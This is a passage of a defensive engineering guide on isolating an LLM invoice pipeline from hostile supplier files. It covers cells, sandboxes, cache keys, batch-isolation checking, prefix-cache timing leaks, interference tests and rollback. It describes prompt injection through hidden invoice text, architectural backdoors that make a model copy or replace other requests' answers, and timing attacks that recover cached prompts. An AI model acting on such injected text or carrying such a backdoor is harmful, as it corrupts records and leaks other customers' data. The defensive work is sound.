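1 − C(W − s, s)/C(W, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When W is large, this is about s²/W, or s times the exposure of fixed shards. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations.

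| Arrangement | Share losing all its workers | Share using at least one compromised worker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 workers, fixed pairs | 25% | 25% |
| 8 workers, shuffled pairs | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2,048 workers, fixed groups of 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2,048 workers, shuffled groups of 4 | 1 in 730 billion | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that the attacker takes over every worker assigned to them and that every other customer's records pass through all of that customer's workers. The exposure at Route 53's size is small, but it is still four times what it would be with fixed groups.

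A batch job that handles confidential records should therefore use fixed cells. AWS's *FAQ* on cells allows shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells. Shuffle sharding inside a cell does not weaken the 1/k limit, because the limit already covers an attacker who can take over the whole cell.

### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

Cells limit the damage after an attacker takes over a worker, while a sandbox makes the takeover harder. The company can give each invoice its own sandbox or share one across a whole cell. A shared sandbox protects other cells, but a hostile file can still affect the next invoice processed in it.

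Workers often stay running, or "warm", between records to avoid the delay of restarting. Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs on demand, works this way. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, data from earlier calls to the same program may remain accessible to later ones. An attacker's code could also stay in memory and alter the next invoice.

In November 2025, AWS introduced a tenant isolation mode for Lambda (AWS, 2025). The caller supplies an identifier for each tenant, meaning a customer or other party whose data needs to stay separate, and Lambda never reuses one tenant's environment for another. Firecracker runs each environment in its own small virtual machine.

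If each supplier is a tenant, its invoices can share a warm environment without giving that supplier access to anyone else's data. Lambda allows 2,500 of these environments for every 1,000 simultaneous calls the function is set to allow, just enough for the 2,500 suppliers in the earlier example. Using a new identifier for every invoice could require 10,000 environments if none closed during the run, and AWS charges extra for each environment it creates.

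In this mode, every tenant's code runs with the same role, so if that role can read all the invoice files, code from a hostile file can read them too. The company still needs a separate credential for each record.

For the invoice job, the safest arrangement is to convert each file in a new sandbox. The sandbox receives one file, returns text and shuts down. It has no credentials, and the company limits its memory, running time and output. If starting a sandbox takes one second, 10,000 starts take about eight minutes with 20 running at a time, which is an acceptable delay for software that has to open files from strangers.

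#### Blocking outbound traffic

The conversion sandbox doesn't need a network connection. Without one, a hostile file can't download more code or send stolen data to an outside address. Trusted code outside the sandbox takes the extracted text and sends it to the model.

Jobs that need to connect to outside services while processing a record should use a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to approved addresses. An attacker may still be able to send data to their own account on an approved service, such as a file-sharing service or a model provider. The proxy should therefore add the company's credentials itself and reject any that the worker supplies. The company should also block workers from looking up domain names directly, because an attacker can hide data in the names a worker looks up.

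These blocks don't stop a leak through the job's normal output, so the output contract still has to limit what each result can contain.

### Caches, search indexes and memory

A cache can connect two cells that share no workers. Cline's release job, for example, loaded components from a cache that its issue-reading job could change. A company can prevent this by building each cache key from more than the item's name or content:

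key = HMAC(K, cell, job version, trust level, content).

K is a secret that only trusted code holds. Including the cell prevents records in one cell from using entries from another. Including the job version stops the job from using old answers after someone changes its instructions. The trust level separates entries written by programs that open untrusted files from those written by programs that don't. A job with powerful credentials should never load an entry from the less trusted group.

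The cache key alone doesn't protect entries if workers can write directly to the cache, since an attacker could overwrite another entry without computing its key. A small cache service should compute the keys and take the cell and trust level from the worker's verified identity.

#### Search indexes

Search indexes need the same separation. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of Pinecone, a search database divided into namespaces. Pinecone enforces a namespace when a query specifies one, but if a developer forgets to include it, the search covers every customer's data. Row-level security in the database is safer because it applies even when the program omits a filter. Lambda's tenant mode also guards against this mistake, because a call without a tenant identifier fails.

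A semantic cache is a particularly poor fit for invoices. It returns a stored answer when a new request is similar enough to an earlier one, and two invoices can be almost identical except for the supplier and amount. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, points out that adding a secret to the key doesn't separate semantic caches, because they match by similarity rather than exact key. They need a separate index for each user or supplier.

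#### What later runs may use

The strictest rules should cover stores that affect next month's run, because a false entry there can outlast the original attack and influence later answers, as the false policy did in Sharma's test.

| Store | What a run may add | Who may use it later |
|---|---|---|
| Usual account codes | A code from the fixed list, under the supplier's verified identity | The same supplier's invoices |
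| List for the duplicate check | Supplier, invoice number and amount | Ordinary code only |
| Search index | Invoice text labelled as untrusted, with its source | Quarantined models in the same cell |
| Worked examples | Nothing automatically | Every invoice, after a person approves the example |
| Agent memory | Nothing | Each run starts with an empty memory |

A person who approves a worked example should see the exact text that the model will receive, because someone looking at the invoice itself would miss the hostile line in white type. Examples invented by staff are safer still, because they need no supplier's text.

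The usual account codes could still carry an error forward. If the hostile invoice gets the wrong code this month, the job may suggest that code again next month. But the error affects only that supplier, and a person can correct it in one place.

### Inside the model server

The model server may process several invoices in one inference batch. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the computation for one invoice still doesn't use the text of another. The server puts the tokens of all the requests into one matrix X, with a row for each token. The model multiplies X by a weight matrix W, and each row of the result depends only on the same row of X. Attention combines rows, but the server restricts it to tokens from the same request.

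In exact arithmetic, the probabilities for request j therefore depend only on its text. Exceptions come from unusual calculations, altered models and shared caches.

#### Calculations that mix requests

Some fast methods of matrix multiplication add rows from different requests together and later subtract the unwanted parts. With low-precision numbers, the subtraction leaves small rounding errors that depend on the other requests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this by processing two requests together and changing only the second one's text. The answer to the first request changed for 26% to 52% of 164 questions, depending on the model and the method. Between 4% and 10% switched from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

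The ordinary low-precision method in SGLang, a widely used model server, caused no such changes. A company that runs its own server can avoid the problem by choosing that method. The rounding errors matter even when every record comes from one company, since they could change an account code. But an attacker would probably find it hard to use them to produce a particular false code.

Dynamic quantisation can have a similar effect. It converts numbers to a coarser scale to save memory and time, and some versions set one scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole inference batch. An extreme value in one request can then change the rounding in another.

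A third source of mixing is the mixture-of-experts design, in which different parts of the network process different tokens. In some versions, each part selects tokens from the whole batch, so requests compete for places. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 that used this competition to leak data, though inefficiently.

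#### Architectural backdoors

In May 2025 Küchler and colleagues showed that an attacker could build a much more efficient leak into a model. The attacker changes the file that describes the model's calculations, and the model behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger. It can then copy another request's answer to the attacker, replace that answer with the attacker's own, or steer that request towards a chosen kind of answer.

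Once triggered, copying and replacing work every time, but steering is less certain. In tests on three small models, its best versions made the victim's answer repeat the victim's prompt 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. An attacker who could read that answer would also have the prompt.

Someone has to alter the model to create this backdoor, so a dishonest supplier can't create it by sending an invoice. To use it, the attacker must also get a request into the same batch as a useful victim's. Küchler and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from converted or modified models that third parties share on public sites such as Hugging Face. A company using a major provider's own service depends on the provider to prevent such changes.

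For an invoice job on the company's own server, replacement is the main concern. An altered model could return the attacker's account code for a competitor's invoice, and the gateway would accept it because the competitor's row has a valid token. Checking that each amount appears in its own invoice would catch many false amounts but not a false code. For a service with many customers, copying is also a concern, because one customer could receive another's confidential answer.

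#### The Batch Isolation Checker

Küchler and colleagues also built the Batch Isolation Checker, which looks for mixing between requests before anyone uses the model. It gives each request in an imaginary batch a different number and follows those numbers through every calculation in the model file to check that each output depends only on its own request.

The checker saves memory by recording only the smallest and largest request numbers that could have influenced each value. A value that depends only on request 3 has the pair (3, 3). If a calculation combines it with a value from request 7, the result has the pair (3, 7), and the checker detects the mixing because the two numbers differ. They also differ for any value later computed from that result, because further calculations can't raise the minimum or lower the maximum.

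The team ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of mixing and found leaks in 269, all caused by dynamic quantisation and apparently unintended. It could do neither for the other 1,050, partly because it needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the file. No check took more than 30 minutes, and a company needs to check each model only once.

A proof applies only to the input sizes checked, so the company has to check every version it plans to run. The checker reads models in ONNX, a common file format, and can't check models whose calculations change as they run. It also doesn't check the server software, so it wouldn't find a fault in the server's cache or a leak through response times.

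If the company can't check its model, it can process one cell at a time, so no inference batch contains records from two cells. This restores the 1/k limit but doesn't protect invoices within the same cell. Little throughput is lost, because 500 invoices are enough to keep the server busy.

#### Requests that slow each other down

Requests can also slow each other down. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed a request with 10,000 tokens of context while the server handled longer ones. Adding one request with 128,000 tokens increased the time per output token by 38%, and adding two increased it by 80%. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) found a worse case in which one valid request nearly stopped the server from completing other users' work.

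This kind of delay matters less to a monthly invoice job than to a service customers are waiting for. The job can reject unusually long invoices, limit the length of each answer and retry requests that take too long. Shuffle sharding is useful here as long as no server handles records from more than one cell.

### Timing leaks from prefix caches

Besides saving money, prefix caching makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner, and that difference can reveal what someone else has sent.

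An attacker who shares a model server with another user can guess how that user's prompt begins and send the guess. A fast reply suggests that the text is already in the cache. By trying different names or numbers and timing the replies, the attacker can gradually recover private details. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing difference is easiest to detect with long shared text, large models and a lightly loaded server, because waiting times on a busy server hide it.

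Addagada measured the time to first token with a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, about the length of the invoice job's instructions. It was 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. Forms and templates are especially exposed because an attacker may know everything except one field. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, but an attacker can check whether a particular one is in the cache with a single request.

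#### Who is at risk

A supplier who emails an invoice can't measure how long the company's model calls take, so this leak doesn't make a hostile invoice more dangerous. It matters when attackers can send their own requests to a server that uses the same cache for their victims' requests. An employee using another application on the same server might be able to do this, but the main concern is a service with many customers.

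Large providers already keep their direct customers' caches separate. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI divides its cache by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Google's Vertex AI by project. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, offers cache separation as an option.

These boundaries may not protect a bookkeeping firm's customers from each other if the firm sends all their requests through one workspace, because the provider treats those customers as one user. The firm can create a separate workspace for each customer or start every prompt with a secret code specific to that customer. With the code, different customers' prompts differ within the first few tokens, so one customer's requests can't reuse another's cache.

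#### Defences and their costs

Separating every user's cache closes the leak, but users can no longer share cached work for the instructions they have in common. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that separation increased the median time to the first token by 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model. In 2026, researchers published several defences with less overhead.

CacheSolidarity records which user created each cached piece of text. When a second user reuses a piece, the system marks it, and later users can't reuse another person's text beyond it. This lets everyone reuse common instructions while making the private details that follow harder to guess. On average, performance stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. But an attacker who is the first to reuse a piece can still confirm a guess, and the system doesn't protect secrets in the first piece.

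Mirage looks for users who try many different continuations of the same sensitive text. It answers the first guess at normal speed, then delays later replies so that cached and uncached text take about the same time. The server still uses the cache, so the delay doesn't waste computing power. In one test, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage reduced the success rate of one published attack from 92.4% to 0.2%.

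Addagada's system, KVGov, adds a secret for each user to the cache key. The calculation takes about 1.3 microseconds, but users no longer share cached text. Addagada also proposes adding the secret only where the private part begins, so that users can still share the instructions before it. With a 2,000-token prefix, this would keep an estimated 93% of the benefit. Addagada tested the original defence only in simulation and hasn't yet measured the second version.

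| Defence | Cost | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | First token 44% to 46% later on a 14-billion-parameter model | Up to 1% of attacks still succeeded in tests, close to guessing |
| CacheSolidarity | Performance within 5% to 10% of full sharing | About 4% of prompts with private details |
| Mirage | Longer delays only when it suspects an attack | One guess at normal speed |
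| KVGov with a later secret | An estimated 7% of the caching benefit | No measurements on a live server |

The invoice job doesn't need the newer defences. If each of its 20 cells has a separate cache, the provider stores the same instructions 20 times instead of once. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to write tokens to the cache and a tenth of the normal price to read them, so the input cost rises from the equivalent of about 7.00 million normal-price tokens to 7.05 million. A separate cache for each of the 2,500 suppliers would raise it to about 12.75 million with no benefit, because the suppliers can't time the calls.

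### Cells for the invoice job

Twenty cells of about 500 invoices each suit this job. Suppose 1,000 invoices come from suppliers in their first year and 500 sensitive ones come from law firms and medical providers. Two cells can hold the new suppliers' invoices and a third can hold the sensitive ones, leaving 17 for the other suppliers. The company assigns all of a supplier's invoices to the same cell and uses last month's invoice counts to keep the cells similar in size.

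Each cell has its own file storage, workers, cache and token-issuing service. It also has its own gateway, whose database role covers only its suppliers' rows. This improves on the single gateway in the earlier design, which needed access to the whole ledger. Every file conversion runs in a new sandbox with no network connection.

The table assumes that the sandbox and the model server keep records separate. It leaves out the totals, which every invoice can affect.

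| What the attacker controls | Other invoices within reach |
|---|---|
| The model call that reads the hostile invoice | 0 |
| The sandbox that converts its file | 0 |
| A worker or gateway in its cell | About 499 |
| The reduce step | 9,999 to read, none to change |
| The control plane | 9,999 |

A hundred cells would reduce the third figure to about 99. But the company would have to maintain 100 sets of storage, keys and database roles, and a mistake in any of them could reconnect the cells. Since the sandboxes should already contain most hostile files, 20 cells are a reasonable compromise. A bookkeeping firm with many customers would have a stronger reason to pay for more cells.

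The control plane needs separate protection because it can change every cell. Only a few administrators should be able to use it, and only from accounts that no worker can access. It should never open an invoice or load anything that a cell has written.

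## Testing the isolation, releasing results and undoing a bad run

One overlooked ledger password or shared cache can let an invoice affect others that the company has separated from it. The company should therefore attack its own pipeline before relying on it. It should also release each month's results in stages and keep the records needed to reverse them.

### The interference test

The test checks whether one invoice affects the results for others by comparing runs that differ in only one invoice. It uses a copy of the pipeline, last month's invoices and a test ledger.

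1. Make two versions of one invoice. The hostile version contains an instruction about other invoices, such as to book them all to the travel account. Its harmless twin has an ordinary sentence with the same number of tokens, so that length alone can't cause a difference.
2. Run the job twice with the twin and count the results that differ. This measures the pipeline's ordinary variation.
3. Run the job with the hostile version, keeping the code, the model and the order of the invoices the same.
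4. Compare every result except the planted invoice's own, row by row. Check separately that the totals moved no further than their limits allow.
5. Repeat with other attacks and other positions in the job.

Comparing only totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, changed a setting that affected only the order of an agent's tool list. Up to 17% of one agent's test outcomes changed, but the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

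The same runs can reveal leaks if the company extends the earlier search for an invented word to every test invoice. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) puts a different random marker in each request and records which marker belongs to which request, so a marker in the wrong place also shows which request the leaked text came from.

A strong model will usually ignore the planted instruction, and the test will then pass even if the isolation is broken. The company should also replace the model call for the planted invoice with a short program that acts like a hijacked model, returning false values, extra fields and very long answers. Another program, running on the worker, uses the token for row 4711 to try to change row 4712, read another invoice's file and connect to an outside address. If several invoices share a prompt, the substitute for the model can't show how the model would answer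 for the others, so testing that requires real attack texts.

### Telling interference from ordinary variation

Identical runs often give different results, even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different answers. A server processes requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The server's batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When the lab switched to calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

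In the lab's speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) also found a substantial slowdown and suggests that this is why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. A company with its own server can turn one on for the interference test, so that any difference in another invoice's result needs an explanation. It can check the mode as *CoRun* (2026) describes, by running 32 prompts one at a time and then together, and comparing every token. Both runs should start with the same cache contents, because *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reusing cached text can change an answer. Some runs should still use the normal settings, since the mode could hide interference inside the model server.

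A company that uses a provider's API usually can't control these details. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs through APIs, 13.8% of outcomes changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Results should vary less for extracting five fields than for the agent tasks they tested, but the company has to measure the variation.

A permutation test can then show whether the hostile invoice adds anything to this variation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use one to compare groups of answers. A version for the invoice job works as follows:

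1. Run the job six times with the hostile invoice and six times with the twin, in random order.
2. For every pair of runs, count the other invoices whose results differ.
3. Calculate D, the average count for pairs of different kinds minus the average for pairs of the same kind.
4. Relabel the 12 runs in all 924 possible ways, with six "hostile" and six "twin" each time, and recalculate D.
5. Find the share of relabellings in which D is at least as large as the real value. This share is the p-value.

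If the hostile text has no effect on the other invoices, the labels are arbitrary and the real D should look typical. The smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.2%.

D is good at detecting attacks that change many results but can miss an attack on one competitor. The company should therefore also list every invoice that has one value in all six hostile runs and another in all six twin runs. If an invoice varies at random between two equally likely account codes, it shows this pattern with probability 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.05%. A hundred such invoices would produce about 0.05 false leads on average.

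Partial effects take more runs to detect. If a hostile invoice lowers another invoice's chance of getting the right code from 98% to 70%, 30 runs with the hostile invoice and 30 without it give just under an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that an attack changes another invoice's result with probability p. The chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

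p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Missing data as data* credits this approximation, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Affected records this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single affected invoice in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 16 records in 10,000.

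Each trial needs a fresh attack and a randomly chosen neighbour. One run with 9,999 unchanged neighbours doesn't count as 9,999 trials, because it tests only one attack text. If each trial compares two jobs of 20 invoices, 3,000 trials take 120,000 model calls, which cost about $1,000 at the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier.

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can write something else. The company should pair the test with structural checks that don't depend on the attack's wording:

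- No shared prompt. Code searches the logged requests for any that contain text from two invoices.
- No wider credential. A script tries each kind of token on the wrong row, field and operation, and lists every other credential that the worker can obtain.
- No unlisted write. Code compares the write logs of the database, file storage and caches with a list of expected writes, which for the ledger is one per invoice.

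Bounite and Iklassov also fixed their problem structurally. They set the tool order with a secret key so that the original setting could no longer affect it, and changing that setting then changed no outcomes. However, a structural check can miss anything the logs don't record, and GitHub's logs never recorded the harmful cache write in the TanStack attack. The company should repeat the checks on every run, and the interference test whenever it changes the model, prompts, code or permissions.

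### Why a detector isn't enough

Suppose the company groups its invoices in fives, which gives 2,000 prompts, and one contains an attack. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both attacked and clean prompts, about the accuracy Yue and Yao reported for their probe, produces

1,999 × 5% ≈ 100 false alarms.

It also has a 5% chance of missing the attack. The probability that a flagged prompt contains the attack is

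0.95 / (0.95 + 99.95) ≈ 0.9%.

The 100 flagged prompts contain 500 invoices, which would take a person almost 17 hours to review at two minutes each. To raise one false alarm per run, the detector would have to flag only 0.05% of clean prompts. Detectors are more useful when attacks are common. If 20 of the 2,000 prompts contained attacks, about 16% of the alarms would be real.

False alarm rates can also be far higher than 5%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence's decisions on 5,000 records. One component of the defence would have flagged 801 benign records on its own, more than half of the benign total.

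A detector is still worth having if an alarm only makes the pipeline rerun the flagged invoices in separate calls, which costs a few dollars for 500 invoices.

### Releasing results in stages

The company can prevent many false results from doing harm by holding a run's results in a separate table until the whole run passes its checks. The payment system and the finance reports can't read this table.

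Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that does this for agents. It makes changes in a copy of the files and holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks all the changes together, then applies or discards them. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to delete files. A check on the folder alone would have allowed the deletions, but Cordon discarded them because their number exceeded a limit.

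Across 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every forbidden action before it took effect, while a set of existing kinds of defence stopped 14. The researchers designed the tasks around the risks that Cordon checks for, so it would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones.

The invoice job can release its results in four steps:

1. Code confirms that the table has exactly one result for each invoice.
2. Code compares the totals, the spread of amounts and the share of invoices needing review with previous months.
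3. The job commits 200 randomly chosen results, and staff compare them with images of the original invoices.
4. If those pass, the job commits the rest one cell at a time.

The 200 results help catch widespread faults. If 1% of results are wrong, the sample contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the probability is only 18%, and a single hostile invoice has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The sample should be random so that a supplier can't arrange to avoid it.

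#### Caps and stopping rules

Caps limit the damage while the job runs. Each invoice may cause one ledger write and at most one standard email. The whole job may make 10,000 ledger writes and send perhaps 200 emails. The job needs its own cap because the limits for single invoices add up, as they do with token spending limits.

Stopping rules end or pause work when something looks wrong, but an attacker may trigger one on purpose to delay other suppliers' payments.

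| Threshold | Reason for it | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt to write to the wrong row | This never happens in a normal run | Take over a worker and stop its cell |
| Failed format checks well above the usual number | The prompt, the model or the code may be faulty | Send many malformed invoices |
| An account code's total 30% away from its usual value | Many results, or one large one, may be wrong | Send one large invoice under a rarely used code |
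| 400 invoices needing review, against a usual 200 | Staff can't check more than this carefully | Send many unclear invoices |

Past runs can help set the number of failures that halts a cell. Suppose 1% of invoices normally fail the format check, an average of five in a cell of 500. If failures are independent, a limit of 10 would halt at least one of the 20 cells by chance in nearly half of all runs. A limit of 15 would cause a false halt less than once in ten years of monthly runs, but a single supplier with 16 invoices could then halt a cell by itself. Code should therefore count each supplier at most once, and the limit should be set from past runs counted the same way.

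The response should also match the source of the problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or blocking an action: pause it, refer it to a person, narrow its permissions, change its details, postpone it or reverse it. If one supplier causes an unusual total or floods the review queue, the job can hold that supplier's invoices and continue with the rest. The whole job should stop only when several unrelated suppliers cross a limit or when the controller or another shared part misbehaves. A worker's attempt to write to the wrong row justifies stopping its cell immediately, even though the attacker may want that, because the attacker may already control the worker. The company can reprocess the cell's other invoices on new workers.

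### Keeping the records that recovery needs

To reverse a bad result, the company has to know where it came from and how later steps used it. This history is called lineage or provenance.

| Stored with each result | Use in recovery |
|---|---|
| Digests (hashes) of the original file and its extracted text | Find exact copies of a hostile invoice |
| Versions of the prompt, model and code | Find every result that a faulty version produced |
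| Cell, worker and time | Find everything that a compromised worker handled |
| Token identifier | Find the ledger write that the token allowed |
| Identifiers of the results and files each step read | Find everything that depends on a bad result |

At 1 kilobyte per result, these records take up about 10 megabytes a month. The gateway and the storage systems should write them, because a compromised worker could leave out its own actions. The company also needs to keep the extracted text, since changing one character in a hostile invoice gives it a different digest.

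The last row of the table lets code find a bad record's descendants, the later results that used it directly or indirectly. The search works like tracing possible paths, but follows what the job actually read and wrote. FlowGuard, the database system from Summers and colleagues, wouldn't provide a history of these reads and writes, because it checks where data came from without saving what it finds.

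*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of this kind to decide which parts of an agent's work to repeat after a user changes the instructions. The system finds the steps that read the changed information and all the steps that depend on them, then reruns only those. Compared with starting again, this cut model calls by 40.6% to 56.0% in two applications. In 48 cases without detailed records, the system had to restart everything. Undoing the effects of a hostile record is a similar problem, except that an attacker may try to hide which steps the record affected.

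There is little research on recovery after an attack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it analysed reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) likewise found that most systems concentrate on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends measuring a rollback against all the descendants found, not just the first bad item. By that standard, a rollback that corrects a ledger row is incomplete if the monthly total still includes the false amount.

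#### Why restoring a backup can make things worse

Restoring last night's ledger doesn't undo what has happened outside it, though it looks simpler than reversing individual entries. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before it had made a payment, and it sent the payment again. They also describe an agent that removes malware from some files and records a clean scan. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release those files as safe.

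The invoice job has similar weaknesses. An old backup may list used tokens as unused, and an invoice may keep its "checked" status after its amount has changed back. It is safer to leave the original entries in place and add new ones that reverse them.

Rerunning the job can also repeat the original fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The company therefore has to remove the hostile invoice and fix the weakness before it reruns anything.

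To prevent double payments, *ACRFence* (2026) logs every irreversible action. If a restored agent repeats an action, ACRFence returns the old response without acting again, and if the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the action. It uses a model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing, but the invoice job can use code because every payment has the same fields. As with ledger rows, the code should identify each payment by the invoice's position in the run, since a rerun may return a slightly different invoice number.

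### Effects that nobody can undo

Wang and colleagues compared recent recovery systems and found that all of them needed a separate way to handle effects already released to outside services. The company can only delay such effects, require approval for them or prevent them.

| Effect | Why reversal may fail | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sent email | The recipient may already have read it | An hour's delay and fixed wording |
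| Payment | The recipient may have moved the money | A three-day delay, with approval for large or unusual payments |
| Leaked data | Nobody can make others forget it or delete every copy | No outlet for data during the run |
| Published file or software | Other people may have copied or installed it | Approval before release |
| Decision based on a false report | Staff may have signed a contract or moved funds | No use of the figures until the checks finish |

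A delay helps only if it is longer than the company usually takes to notice a problem. A person approving results needs to see independent evidence, such as the purchase order and an image of the invoice, because someone who sees only the model's answer will probably approve a false amount that looks reasonable.

### Finding the hostile invoice a day late

Suppose the hostile invoice shows $1,000 on the page, but its hidden text made the model return $10,000. All the results are in the ledger. The next day, a clerk compares the invoice with its purchase order and notices the difference. Payments wait three days, so the money hasn't left.

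In the well-divided design, the company takes these steps:

1. It pauses payments to the supplier and searches the text of all 10,000 invoices for the hidden line.
2. It looks up the invoice's descendants. There are seven: the ledger row, an entry in the duplicate-check list, the scheduled payment, the total owed, the total and median for one account code, and the finance summary.
3. It cancels the payment, adds a ledger entry of −$9,000 and corrects the duplicate-check entry.
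4. Code recalculates the three figures, and a model drafts the summary again.
5. A person checks the supplier's other invoices, of which there are 15 if it is one of the larger suppliers.

The logs should also show that the invoice had its own prompt and that its token allowed only one write. If they contain signs that the file took over a worker, the company has to reprocess all 500 invoices in that cell.

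The undivided design groups 50 invoices in each prompt and gives the model a credential for the whole ledger. In that design, the hostile invoice could have influenced 7,849 other results as the job produced them. The job had finished the remaining 2,150 before it reached the hostile invoice, but the model could still have changed their ledger rows afterwards. If the company logged the model's earlier answers, code can compare those rows with the log. Otherwise, the company has to process all 10,000 invoices again.

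| Work to redo or check | Well-divided design | Undivided design |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices to process again | 1 | 7,850 |
| Ledger rows to compare with logged answers | 0 | 2,150 |
| Suppliers' stored account codes to check | 1 | 2,500 |
| Worked examples to discard | 0 | 20 |
| Earlier months' ledger rows to check | 0 | All that the credential could change |
| Emails to check | 0 | All that the model sent after reading the invoice |

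Discarding the 20 worked examples protects next month's 10,000 results. The company also has to replace the ledger credential and confirm that the old one no longer works, the step that failed at Cline. If the emails contain other suppliers' prices, the company can only tell those suppliers and try to limit the harm.

The model calls for the rerun would cost less than $100, so most of the expense is staff time. Checking 7,850 invoices by hand at two minutes each would take about 260 hours. Staff could check only the invoices whose results changed in the rerun, but some results would change by chance. If 1% do, staff would have about 80 invoices to check in addition to the ones the attack changed.
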